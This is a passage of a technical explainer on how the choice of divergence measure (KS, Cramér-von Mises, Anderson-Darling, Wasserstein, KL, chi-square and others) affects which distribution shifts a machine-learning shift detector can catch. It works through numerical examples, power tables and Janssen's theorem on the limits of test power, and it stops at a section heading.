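# How the choice of divergence measure shapes which failures a shift detector can catch

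## What a shift detector compares, and what its divergence measures

A machine-learning model learns from one collection of data and then works on another. If the two collections follow different probability distributions, which is called distribution shift, the model can lose accuracy without producing an error message. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) measured such a loss on aerial photographs. An image classifier correctly labelled 98% of held-out photographs, but only 84% of photographs of the same kinds of scene from a second collection.

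Checking the model's answers against true labels would reveal the loss directly. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that after deployment those labels often arrive late or never. Operators therefore commonly watch the inputs instead, using a program called a shift detector, which compares a reference sample with a production sample. The reference sample contains inputs known to be normal, usually held out from the model's training or validation data. The production sample is a batch of inputs that the operator collects after deployment. The detector raises an alarm when the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

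A shift detector needs a divergence, a number that measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are the same. Each divergence gives heavy weight to some differences and little to others, so the choice of divergence determines which changes the detector catches from a given amount of data.

### From inputs to an alarm

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats shift detection as a pipeline, and most later work follows the same plan. The first step turns each input into a representation, the set of features on which the detector compares inputs. A colour image from CIFAR-10, one of the paper's datasets, is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Principal components analysis, which keeps the directions along which the images vary most, reduces these to 32. A classifier's output reduces them to ten, one probability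 for each class. Many different images have the same short list of numbers, so the images can change while the representation stays the same, and no divergence computed on the representation can detect that change. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they are very rare when nobody is trying to fool the detector.

The detector then computes a divergence, which reduces two sets of representations to one number. Software libraries offer several options. Almansour and Tonguz evaluated four detectors from Alibi Detect (Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, least-squares density difference and maximum mean discrepancy) and four from NannyML (Hellinger, Jensen-Shannon, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein). Only the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (KS test) appears on both lists.

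The detector then reports a shift if the divergence exceeds a threshold. Some users fix this threshold in advance. For example, credit-risk teams monitor their models with the population stability index (PSI), and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) says the practice is to recalibrate a model when its PSI exceeds 0.10. A fixed threshold doesn't account for sample size. Two small samples from the same distribution differ more by chance than two large ones, so the same threshold can produce many false alarms on small batches and almost none on large ones. A statistical test avoids this by calculating the threshold from the data.

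The last step is the alarm, which somebody has to act on. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) observes that a detection in older systems set off cheap automatic retraining, whereas modern models can be difficult and expensive to adapt. False alarms therefore waste more money and effort than they used to. They also accumulate, because a deployed detector runs repeatedly. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, applied to one batch a day, gives about 18 false alarms a year when nothing has changed.

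A detector of this kind judges a batch of inputs as a whole. Almansour and Tonguz call this window-level detection, as distinct from sample-level detection, which scores each input on its own. The two methods can give different results. If a roadside camera stops sending night photographs, each daytime photograph that still arrives is ordinary, and only the batch shows that something is missing. One odd photograph can also get a high outlier score even though the batch matches the reference sample, which contains some odd photographs too.

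### Level, power and the permutation test

A two-sample test is a rule for deciding from two samples whether they came from the same distribution. It is wrong if it raises an alarm when the distributions are equal or fails to raise one when they differ. The level of a test is the false alarm rate its user sets, usually 5%. Its power is the probability that it raises an alarm when a given difference is present. With a level of 5% and a power of 80% against a particular shift, a test raises an alarm on about 50 of 1,000 unshifted batches and about 800 of 1,000 batches with that shift.

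A test's power depends on the difference between the distributions and on the sample size. For example, suppose the reference inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the production mean has moved by 0.5. A test that compares the two sample means at the 5% level has a power of about 35% with 20 inputs in each sample, 71% with 50, and 99.9% with 200. A test is consistent against a difference if its power tends to 1 as the samples grow, and simply "consistent" if that holds for every fixed difference. The comparison of means is not consistent in this broader sense, because if only the spread of the inputs changes, its power stays near 5% however many inputs arrive.

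The usual way to set the threshold is a permutation test, which recomputes the statistic after randomly reassigning the inputs to the two samples. Suppose the reference sample is 1, 2, 3, 5, the production sample is 4, 6, 7, 8, and the statistic is the absolute difference between their means, here 6.25 − 2.75 = 3.5. There are 70 ways to divide these eight numbers into a first and a second group of four. Four of them give a difference of 3.5 or more, and 4/70 is 0.057, so a test at the 5% level raises no alarm. If the samples were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8, only two divisions would reach the observed difference of 4, and the test would raise an alarm because 2/70 is 0.029.

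With realistic samples nobody can go through every division, so the program tries a random selection of them. If it tries L, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of reassignments that reach the observed value) / (L + 1),

a formula that *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) sets out together with the exact version. Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, use 199 reassignments. With the observed value that makes 200 numbers, and the test raises an alarm if the observed one is among the ten largest. The argument for the level is short. If both samples came from the same distribution, the real assignment is no more special than any random one, so it lands among the top ten of 200 in 5% of cases. (Ties need a random tie-break for the rate to be exact.)

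That argument holds for any statistic, so any divergence can go into a permutation test and produce the same false alarm rate, which makes a fair comparison possible. The raw values can't be compared directly because different divergences have different scales. Even two versions of the same divergence can be incomparable. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) makes this point about maximum mean discrepancy with different settings, and compares the settings by their power at a fixed level.

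Consistency describes a test's behaviour as samples grow without limit, and guarantees nothing about detecting an unknown difference at a fixed sample size. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows this with an example. Draw m² inputs from a distribution p, and let q be the distribution that picks one of those stored inputs at random. If p is continuous, the two distributions are very different, because q has at most m² possible values. But m draws from q have a more than 60% chance of containing no repeats, and in that case they are distributed exactly like m fresh draws from p, so no test can tell the difference. A test can have high power at a given sample size only against some kinds of change, and the choice of divergence largely determines which.

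### Two families of divergence

Most of the common measures belong to one of two families. The first starts from the density ratio, which is how many times likelier an input is under the production distribution than under the reference distribution. Write p for the reference distribution, q for the production distribution and r(x) = q(x)/p(x) for the ratio. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio and averages the result over the reference distribution:

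D(q, p) = ∫ p(x) f(r(x)) dx.

Csiszár, and independently Ali and Silvey, introduced f-divergences in the 1960s. They are never negative, and *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) states that they are zero only for equal distributions, provided that f is strictly convex at 1.

The function f determines how much a large ratio counts. Suppose 10% of the roadside camera's reference photographs are night scenes, and the share in production rises to 20%. The ratio is 2 for night scenes and 8/9 for day scenes. The chi-square divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)², which gives 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.111, with nine tenths of that coming from the night scenes. Total variation uses f(t) = |t − 1|/2, which gives 0.10, half from night scenes and half from day scenes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the same change is 0.044. The PSI, which is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler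 divergences in both directions, computed on binned data, is 0.081. This is below the fixed cut-off of 0.10, so doubling the share of night photographs would not trigger recalibration, whatever the batch size.

An integral probability metric works with differences in averages. Choose a class G of functions that assign a number to each input, and find the function whose average differs most between the two distributions:

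D(q, p) = the largest value, over all g in G, of | average of g under q − average of g under p |.

The witness function is the function that shows the largest difference between two distributions. It shows where they differ as well as by how much. Gretton and colleagues plot one for a normal and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It is negative at the Laplace distribution's sharper peak and in its heavier tails, and positive in between.

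The class G determines the divergence, as f does in the first family. The KS test uses step functions, which are 1 up to some point and 0 beyond it, so it finds the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The Wasserstein distance uses functions whose slope never exceeds 1, and it equals the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses smooth functions generated by a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are.

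| Measure | Family | Function f(t), or class of functions G |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | f-divergence | t log t |
| Chi-square | f-divergence | (t − 1)² |
| Squared Hellinger | f-divergence | (√t − 1)² |
| Jensen-Shannon | f-divergence | ½ (t log t − (1 + t) log((1 + t)/2)) |
| PSI | f-divergence on binned data | (t − 1) log t |
| Total variation | both | half the absolute value of t − 1; all functions with values between 0 and 1 |
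| KS | integral probability metric | step functions |
| Wasserstein | integral probability metric | functions with slope at most 1 |
| MMD | integral probability metric | functions of norm at most 1 in the kernel's space |

Total variation belongs to both families because it can also be written as a difference in averages. The camera's 0.10, for example, is 20% minus 10%, the two averages of the function that is 1 on night scenes and 0 elsewhere. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) proves that total variation is the only non-trivial measure the families share.

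The main practical difference is that the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the values are, while f-divergences ignore this. Suppose every reference input equals 0 and every production input equals 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, and it rises to 100 if the production inputs all equal 100 instead. Any given f-divergence is the same in both cases, because the samples have no value in common. The same property makes f-divergences awkward to estimate. Two finite samples of a continuous quantity almost never share an exact value, so the total variation between the raw samples is 1 even if both came from the same distribution. A detector that uses an f-divergence therefore has to bin the data first or estimate the density ratio in some other way.

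Integral probability metrics avoid that problem only if G is small enough. Gretton and colleagues explain that the class must be rich enough for the divergence to be zero only when the distributions are equal, but restrictive enough for the estimate from samples to converge quickly. A class can easily fail the first requirement. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, MMD is zero between any two distributions that have the same mean and variance, whatever their shapes.

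### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

All these measures compare inputs, but a model can fail for reasons that don't appear in the inputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the standard types of shift with medical examples. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a hospital begins to treat older patients. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, as when influenza becomes more common in winter. In concept drift, the relation between input and label changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same, as can happen after new medical guidelines.

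A detector that monitors the inputs measures covariate shift directly, but it can detect label shift only through the resulting change in the inputs. Suppose that 80% of influenza patients and 5% of other patients have a fever, and that the share of patients with influenza rises from 5% to 15%. The share with a fever then rises from 8.75% to 16.25%, so a change of 10 percentage points in the labels produces a change of 7.5 points in the input. If fever were equally common in both groups, the input would not change. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which repeats the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, describes MMD tests as detecting the removal of a class through this indirect effect. The classifier's outputs can be a good representation for detecting label shift. Rabanser and colleagues cite a result that, under label shift, a change in the inputs always appears in the outputs if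 the classifier's confusion matrix (its table of true against predicted labels) is invertible.

A detector that compares input distributions cannot catch pure concept drift, because the two distributions are equal and every divergence between them is zero. Detecting the change requires labels. Leest and colleagues also stress that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model.

### Four shifts of a single variable

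Divergences are easiest to compare on one variable, which could be any feature of a representation, such as the brightness of an image after rescaling. Suppose the reference distribution is the standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each sample contains 10,000 inputs. Four production distributions each differ from this reference in a different way.

- **Shift A, location.** The mean moves to 0.05 and nothing else changes.
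- **Shift B, spread.** The standard deviation rises to 1.1.
- **Shift C, shape.** Half the inputs come from a normal distribution centred at −0.8 and half from one centred at 0.8, both with standard deviation 0.6.
- **Shift D, rare cluster.** A fraction of 0.1% of the inputs comes from a normal distribution centred at 8 with standard deviation 1, and the rest from the reference distribution.

Shift C has the same mean as the reference and the same variance, 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, but a different shape. The density at 0 falls from 0.40 to 0.27, and a hump appears on either side. Shift D is an example of contamination, in which a new source supplies a fraction ε of the production inputs, called the contamination fraction. Here ε is 0.001, or about ten inputs in the sample.

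| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected inputs beyond ±4, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Shift A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Shift B | 0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Shift C | 0 | 1 | under 0.001 |
| Shift D | 0.008 | 1.03 | 10.6 |

The ten or so cluster inputs in shift D lie far outside anything the reference sample is likely to contain, yet they move the mean less than a sixth as far as shift A does.

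## Tests on a single variable: location, spread and tails

A detector that monitors one variable can compare the cumulative distribution functions of the reference sample, F, and the production sample, G. For each value x, F(x) and G(x) are the shares of inputs in each sample at or below x. If both samples come from the same distribution, the two curves nearly coincide. The classical tests differ in how they turn the gap between the curves into a single number.

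### Five ways to measure the gap

Let H be the cumulative distribution function of the two samples pooled together. The five statistics are:

- KS: the largest value of |F(x) − G(x)|
- Kuiper: the largest value of F(x) − G(x) plus the largest value of G(x) − F(x)
- Cramér-von Mises: the average of (F(x) − G(x))² over all inputs in both samples
- Anderson-Darling: the average of (F(x) − G(x))² / [H(x)(1 − H(x))] over the same inputs
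- Wasserstein: ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx, the area between the curves

*Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data* (2025) lists the first four in nearly this form, with sums in place of averages.

The first four statistics depend only on the order of the inputs. Suppose a fraud detector monitors payments, the reference sample is 10, 20, 30 and 1,000 dollars, and the production sample is 10, 20, 30 and 1,001 dollars. The KS statistic is 1/4, because the cumulative distributions differ by 1/4 between 1,000 and 1,001 dollars. Raising the last production payment to 5,000 dollars leaves the order and the KS statistic unchanged, but increases the Wasserstein distance from 0.25 to 1,000 dollars. Replacing every payment by its logarithm also preserves the order, so it changes the Wasserstein distance but not the first four statistics. A user of the Wasserstein distance therefore has to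 choose a scale on which differences between inputs are meaningful.

*On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) explains that in one dimension the Wasserstein distance compares quantile functions, which give the value at each rank. For two samples of equal size, a program sorts both, pairs the values of equal rank and averages the distances within pairs. Data with many variables have no such sorted order, which makes the distance much harder to estimate.

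Because the first four statistics depend only on the order of the values, they also have simpler thresholds. When a continuous variable has not shifted, each of these statistics has the same distribution whatever the variable's own distribution, so one table works for every feature. Stephens (1972), in *EDF Statistics for Goodness-of-Fit*, gives large-sample 5% points of 1.358 for KS, 1.747 for Kuiper, 0.461 for Cramér-von Mises and 2.492 for Anderson-Darling. For samples of n and m inputs, the user compares these values with the KS and Kuiper statistics multiplied by √(nm/(n + m)), and the other two multiplied by nm/(n + m). With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the KS threshold is 0.0192 and the Kuiper threshold is 0.0247. The Wasserstein distance needs a permutation test because its chance variation depends on the variable's units and the shape of its distribution.

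### The middle and the tails

Chance makes the two curves differ more in the middle than at the ends. If nothing has shifted, the gap at x has a standard error of √(H(x)(1 − H(x))(1/n + 1/m)). With 10,000 inputs in each sample, this is 0.0071 at the median and 0.0014 at the first percentile. The KS test applies the same threshold everywhere, which is 2.7 standard errors at the median but 13.6 at the first percentile. The share of inputs below the reference's first percentile would have to rise from 1% to 2.9% for the gap there to cross the threshold, while a test of that share alone would reach significance at about 1.3%.

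*A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (Dowd, 2020) explains the Anderson-Darling divisor as a correction for this uneven noise, though Dowd's version of the statistic uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones. The divisor H(1 − H) is 0.25 at the median and 0.0099 at the first percentile, so the same squared gap counts about 25 times as much at the first percentile as at the median.

The Wasserstein distance also gives weight to the tails, but it does so because inputs are sparse there. The central 1% of a standard normal distribution spans about 0.025 units, whereas the 1% around the first percentile spans about 0.4. A gap between the cumulative distribution curves therefore covers a wider interval in the tail and adds more area.

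Linden (2026), in *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests*, measured how much the weighting matters. Each simulation had 4,000 observations in three groups, one of which differed from the other two. One change lowered values near the 25th percentile and raised values near the 75th. Another did the same near the 5th and 95th percentiles, but moved fewer values and moved them further. A third shifted the whole group by a tenth of a standard deviation.

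| Change | KS power | Cramér-von Mises power | Anderson-Darling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the 25th and 75th percentiles | 98% | 58% | 71% |
| Near the 5th and 95th percentiles | 6% | 7% | 62% |
| Whole group | 44% | 51% | 53% |

The KS test did best on the central change because it uses the largest gap between the curves, whereas averaging dilutes a narrow gap with all the places where the curves agree. In the tails, its detection rate was barely above its false alarm rate. Linden's companion study of two groups, *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests* (2026), found the same pattern when the observations had externally supplied weights. When the weights came from a model fitted to the data, the Anderson-Darling test was the most powerful on the central change too.

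### Shifts A, B and C

Shift A moves the mean of a standard normal variable to 0.05, shift B raises its standard deviation to 1.1, and shift C splits it into two humps with the same overall mean and variance. The table shows the five statistics for these shifts, with 10,000 inputs in each sample. The KS, Kuiper and Wasserstein rows give the true distances between the distributions. The other two rows give the expected value of the sample statistic, multiplied by 5,000 to match Stephens's table.

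| Statistic | 5% threshold | A: location | B: spread | C: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.0192 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Kuiper | 0.0247 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 0.46 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Anderson-Darling | 2.49 | 7.0 | 13.3 | 26.1 |
| Wasserstein | by permutation | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.10 |

For comparison, two samples of this size from the reference distribution itself are on average 0.018 apart in Wasserstein distance.

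For shift A, the best simple test compares the two means. They differ by 0.05 with a standard error of 0.014, or 3.5 standard errors, and the test raises an alarm 94% of the time. The true KS gap of 0.020 barely exceeds the KS test's threshold, but chance usually makes the largest gap in a sample bigger than the true one, so the KS test still raises an alarm more than 70% of the time.

For shift B, a variance test gives a difference of about 9.5 standard errors. The KS gap is largest near x = −1.05 and x = 1.05, where it is only 4.5 standard errors. It has opposite signs at those two points because the wider distribution has more inputs in both tails. The Kuiper statistic adds the sizes of the two gaps and reaches nearly twice its threshold. On shift A, the gap has the same sign everywhere, so the Kuiper statistic is no larger than the KS statistic, but its threshold is higher.

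All five statistics are largest on shift C, which tests of means and variances do not detect at any sample size. This is because the share of inputs between the reference's quartiles falls from 50% to 41% under shift C but only to 46% under shift B. Measured by ranks, shift C looks like a strong increase in spread, although the variance has not changed.

Shift D, the rare cluster, produces a KS gap of about 0.001, far below the threshold. Finding how rare a cluster each statistic can detect requires a separate calculation.

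Simulations broadly agree with these examples. Stephens found that KS and Cramér-von Mises were better at detecting changes in mean, while Kuiper's test and Watson's test, a relative of Cramér-von Mises, were better at detecting changes in variance. KS was the most widely used of the four but tended to be the least powerful overall. Dowd compared samples of 50 and found that most general-purpose tests came close to the t-test on changes in mean, but KS and Kuiper fell behind. On changes in variance, the F-test was well ahead. Next came Dowd's own statistic, which divides the gap between the curves by H(1 − H) before computing the area, followed by Kuiper and Wasserstein.

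*Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (2024) covers a wider range of cases. In its goodness-of-fit cases with mixed kinds of difference, Anderson-Darling had an average power of 59%, Kuiper and Wasserstein 57%, Cramér-von Mises 53% and KS 50%. Anderson-Darling came close to the best test in 52% of the cases and KS in 15%. These averages depend on which differences the study included, so they are more useful for choosing a default test than for predicting power against a particular failure.

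### Components and their weights

The Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling statistics include every gap between the curves, but they respond to some patterns of change much more than to others. A decomposition that Durbin and Knott published in 1972 makes the preference exact. Give each input its rank position u in the pooled samples, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. In large samples, the Cramér-von Mises statistic, multiplied by nm/(n + m), is

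z₁²/π² + z₂²/(4π²) + z₃²/(9π²) + …

Here z_j is the difference between the two samples' averages of √2 cos(jπu), in standard errors. If nothing has shifted, the z_j are independent standard normal variables. Liese and Liu (2011), in *Randomized Goodness of Fit Tests*, derive the same weights, 1/(j²π²), from the random process that the gap between the curves follows in large samples.

Each component corresponds to a pattern of change:

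- The first cosine falls steadily from the lowest rank to the highest, so z₁ responds to a change in location.
- The second is high at both ends and low in the middle, so z₂ responds to a change in spread.
- The third changes sign three times and is asymmetric, so z₃ responds to skew.
- Later cosines oscillate faster and respond to finer detail.

When nothing has shifted, every z_j² averages 1, so each component's share of the statistic's expected value is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. The Cramér-von Mises weights add up to 1/6, of which the first component contributes 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. The Anderson-Darling statistic has a similar decomposition, with polynomials in place of cosines and weights of 1/(j(j + 1)), which add up to 1. Its first component contributes 50%, the second 17% and the third 8%. Anderson-Darling therefore gives more weight to spread and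 finer detail than Cramér-von Mises does, though location still has the largest share.

The weights explain why the Cramér-von Mises statistic responds so similarly to shifts A and B. The evidence in a sample grows with the square of the number of standard errors, so shift B, at 9.5, carries about seven times as much evidence as shift A, at 3.5. Liese and Liu's coefficients imply that 90% of the evidence from a small change in a normal mean falls in the first component. Shift B has no evidence in the first component and about 55% in the second, which Cramér-von Mises weights only a quarter as heavily as the first. As a result, shift A adds 1.1 to the expected statistic and shift B only 1.4. With Anderson-Darling, they add 6.0 and 12.3.

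Preprocessing can remove a component. Liese and Liu study a normal model whose mean the analyst estimates from the sample under test. The estimate absorbs most of any change in the first component, so the test has poor power against such changes and its best power against changes in the second. A monitoring system that recentres each production batch on its own mean would miss shifts in location for the same reason.

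A finer pattern shows how small the later weights become. Suppose a new compression setting makes brightness values bunch around five levels, so that the density ratio is 1 + 0.1√2 cos(10πu), which varies between 0.86 and 1.14. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, a test of the tenth component alone would show a difference of 7.1 standard errors, twice that of the comparison of means for shift A. But none of the KS, Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling tests is likely to detect the ripple, because its excesses and deficits cancel over short distances. The largest gap between the cumulative curves is only 0.0045, less than a quarter of the KS threshold. The ripple adds 0.05 to the Cramér-von Mises statistic, whose threshold is 0.46, and about 0.5 to the Anderson-Darling statistic, whose threshold is 2.49.

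Inglot and Ledwina (1996), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity*, describe this as a general weakness. They conclude from simulations and theory that KS and Cramér-von Mises detect only a few kinds of smooth change reasonably often at moderate sample sizes. They cite earlier theoretical work that found each test behaves much like one designed for a single pattern.

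### Janssen's theorem

No choice of weights removes the problem. Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that every nonparametric test has power close to its level except in finitely many directions of change. A direction is a function h(x) with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference distribution. A shift in that direction multiplies the reference density by 1 + ηh(x), for some small η, to give the production density. Two directions are orthogonal if they are uncorrelated under the reference distribution, as the cosines above are.

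The theorem compares changes of equal strength. With a known reference distribution and n production inputs, the strength is K = η√n, the number of standard errors by which the average of h moves. Janssen shows that for any level, maximum strength K and margin, a test's power differs from its level by no more than the margin in every direction orthogonal to some finite set of directions. The set depends on the test, but the same bound on its size holds for all tests.

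A short argument shows where the limit comes from. Let α be the level, and let the alarm be a variable equal to 1 when the test raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. Under the reference distribution its variance is α(1 − α). The test's power against a change, minus α, equals the covariance between the alarm and the likelihood ratio of the whole sample, which is the product of the density ratios of its inputs. Orthogonal directions have uncorrelated likelihood ratios, each with a variance of at most exp(K²) − 1. The squared correlations of one variable with any number of uncorrelated variables cannot add up to more than 1. Hence, over any collection of orthogonal directions,

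sum of (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

At the 5% level and K = 2, the right-hand side is 2.55. A test designed for one direction of this strength has about 52% power. A test with at least 45% power in each of 16 orthogonal directions would need a sum of at least 16 × 0.40² = 2.56, which exceeds the bound. No test can therefore reach 45% power in more than 15 of the infinitely many orthogonal directions.

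The bound rises very quickly with K. At K = 3.5, about the strength of shift A, it would allow a power of 55% in tens of thousands of orthogonal directions. For changes of that strength, the component weights explain why KS or Cramér-von Mises misses a particular pattern, and the theorem does not. Janssen reports that the KS test is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to changes in the median, and that its leading component dominates all the others.

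Janssen's theorem is compatible with the consistency of these tests. Consistency concerns a fixed difference, whose strength K grows with the square root of the sample size, whereas the theorem holds K fixed, so the differences it considers shrink as the samples grow. In the brightness ripple example, the KS threshold falls to the size of the gap, 0.0045, when each sample has about 180,000 inputs. The KS test will almost certainly detect the ripple with many more inputs than that, but consistency does not guarantee detection at 10,000.

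A test's designer can still choose which kinds of shift the test is most sensitive to. Neyman's smooth test adds up the first k squared components with equal weights. With k = 1, it detects shift A about 92% of the time but has almost no power against the ripple. With k = 10, it detects the ripple almost always, but its power against shift A falls to about 65% because the nine extra components add noise and raise the threshold. In *Durbin–Knott Components and Transformations of the Cramér-von Mises Test*, Martynov proposes a more gradual adjustment, which changes the components' weights to make the test sensitive to other patterns.

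Inglot and Ledwina study a version of Neyman's test that chooses k from the data, using a criterion that penalises extra components. They prove that it is asymptotically as efficient as the best test for each of a large set of changes, whereas KS and Cramér-von Mises achieve this in only one direction. Janssen objects that their proof lets the false alarm rate fall towards zero and considers changes that shrink more slowly than 1/√n. If the level stays at 5% and K stays fixed, the criterion almost always chooses k = 1 in large samples, and the test then has no power beyond its level in directions orthogonal to the first. The KS test keeps at least a little power in every direction. Janssen still thinks data-driven tests are worthwhile, but recommends a criterion that does not settle on k = 1 when nothing has changed. Janssen's conditions are more relevant to a shift detector with a fixed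 false alarm rate.

Janssen's finite-sample theorem concerns goodness of fit, where the analyst knows the reference distribution exactly. *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) defines the KS, Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling statistics for this setting, comparing the production curve with a known curve F₀. A shift detector has only a reference sample. Janssen notes that both problems lead to the same limiting model as samples grow, so the large-sample theorem also applies to two samples of sizes n and m, with nm/(n + m) in place of n. Two samples of 10,000 then provide as much information as 5,000 production inputs compared with a known reference.

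The limit on power also applies to two-sample tests at finite sample sizes. An analyst who knew the reference distribution could generate a reference sample from it and run any two-sample test, so a limit on all tests in that easier problem also covers two-sample tests. The strength K in that limit depends only on the number of production inputs, so the bound is somewhat looser than the large-sample one.

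### Wasserstein-based tests with 50 observations

Clément-Cottuz, Bérar and Gasso (2026), in *Two-sample test with Wasserstein distance on Gaussian samples*, compare tests on much smaller samples. They use the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages the squared distances between values of equal rank. It splits into three parts:

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 s₁s₂(1 − ρ),

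where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the sorted samples. The last part measures the difference in shape. For the true distributions, shift A gives 0.0025, all from the means, and shift B gives 0.010, all from the standard deviations. Shift C gives about 0.014, all from shape.

Their Gaussian Wasserstein test assumes that the reference distribution is normal and sets its threshold with a log-normal approximation. They also combine its p-value with those of the t-test and the F-test. The table gives the power of each test with 50 observations per sample, a standard normal reference and a significance level of 5%. The "t and F" column shows results for combining only the t-test and the F-test. In the mixtures, the stated share of observations comes from a second normal distribution and the rest from the reference.

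| Production distribution | Gaussian Wasserstein | Wasserstein, t and F | t and F | KS | Kuiper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1 degree of freedom | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 57% |
| Student, 2 degrees of freedom | 95% | 94% | 92% | 5% | 19% |
| Mixture, 25% with mean 0, variance 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% | 38% |
| Mixture, 50% with mean 2, variance 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 88% |
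| Mixture, 25% with mean 10, variance 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% | 48% |
| Mixture, 50% with mean 10, variance 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Mixture, 25% with mean 1, variance 5 | 74% | 71% | 66% | 9% | 14% |
| Logistic, scale 1 | 95% | 95% | 94% | 17% | 60% |
| Exponential, shifted to mean 0 | 49% | 27% | 16% | 24% | 67% |
| Standard normal (false alarms) | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.8% |

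When the data shift to a Student distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which has the same median as the reference but much heavier tails, the KS test rejects no more often than it would with no shift. The largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions is 0.07, while the large-sample KS threshold with 50 observations in each sample is 0.27. The KS statistic does not depend on the size of the extreme values, which dominates the Wasserstein distance.

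All but one of these alternatives are more spread out than the reference, and on those the combination of the t-test and the F-test is nearly as powerful as the Gaussian Wasserstein test. Most of the Gaussian Wasserstein test's advantage over KS therefore comes from responding to variance. The exception is the shifted exponential distribution, which has the same mean and variance as the reference and differs only in shape. On that alternative, the Gaussian Wasserstein test has three times the power of the t and F combination, but Kuiper's test has more power than either.

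The Gaussian Wasserstein test is also poor at detecting slight decreases in spread. With 40 observations per sample, Clément-Cottuz and colleagues found that its power drops below the 5% level when the production standard deviation is slightly less than 1. A sample with a slightly smaller spread contains fewer extreme values, so it tends to lie closer to the reference sample than a second reference sample would. A sensor whose readings had begun to vary slightly less would therefore set off fewer alarms than a healthy one. Adding the F-test to the combination removes most of this weakness, because the F-test responds to falls in variance as well as rises.

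## Divergences built on density ratios, and classifiers that estimate them

The f-divergences compare densities instead of cumulative distribution functions. They differ only in the function f that each applies to the density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x), so we can compare them by evaluating each f at the same ratio.

### What each divergence assigns to a ratio

The Kullback-Leibler divergence has two directions. KL(q, p) is the average of log r over production inputs, and KL(p, q) is the average of −log r over reference inputs. The PSI is the sum of the two, so it is symmetric. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also symmetric, because it averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of p and of q from their equal mixture.

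Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f does not change the divergence, because r − 1 averages to zero over the reference distribution. The table uses the version of each function that has its minimum, zero, at a ratio of 1. The last column matters when all ratios are close to 1.

| Divergence | f(t) | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 100 | Multiple of chi-square near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
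| KL(q, p) | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.39 | 362 | 1/2 |
| KL(p, q) | t − 1 − log t | infinite | 0.19 | 0 | 0.31 | 94 | 1/2 |
| PSI | (t − 1) log t | infinite | 0.35 | 0 | 0.69 | 456 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ (t log t − (1 + t) log((1 + t)/2)) | 0.35 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.085 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 9,801 | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.17 | 81 | 1/4 |
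| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 49.5 | none |

Each entry is a contribution per unit of reference probability. Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.01% of the reference distribution and 1% of the production distribution, a ratio of 100. It adds 0.0001 × 9,801 = 0.98 to the chi-square divergence, 0.036 to KL(q, p) and 0.005 to total variation.

### Mild shifts and extreme ratios

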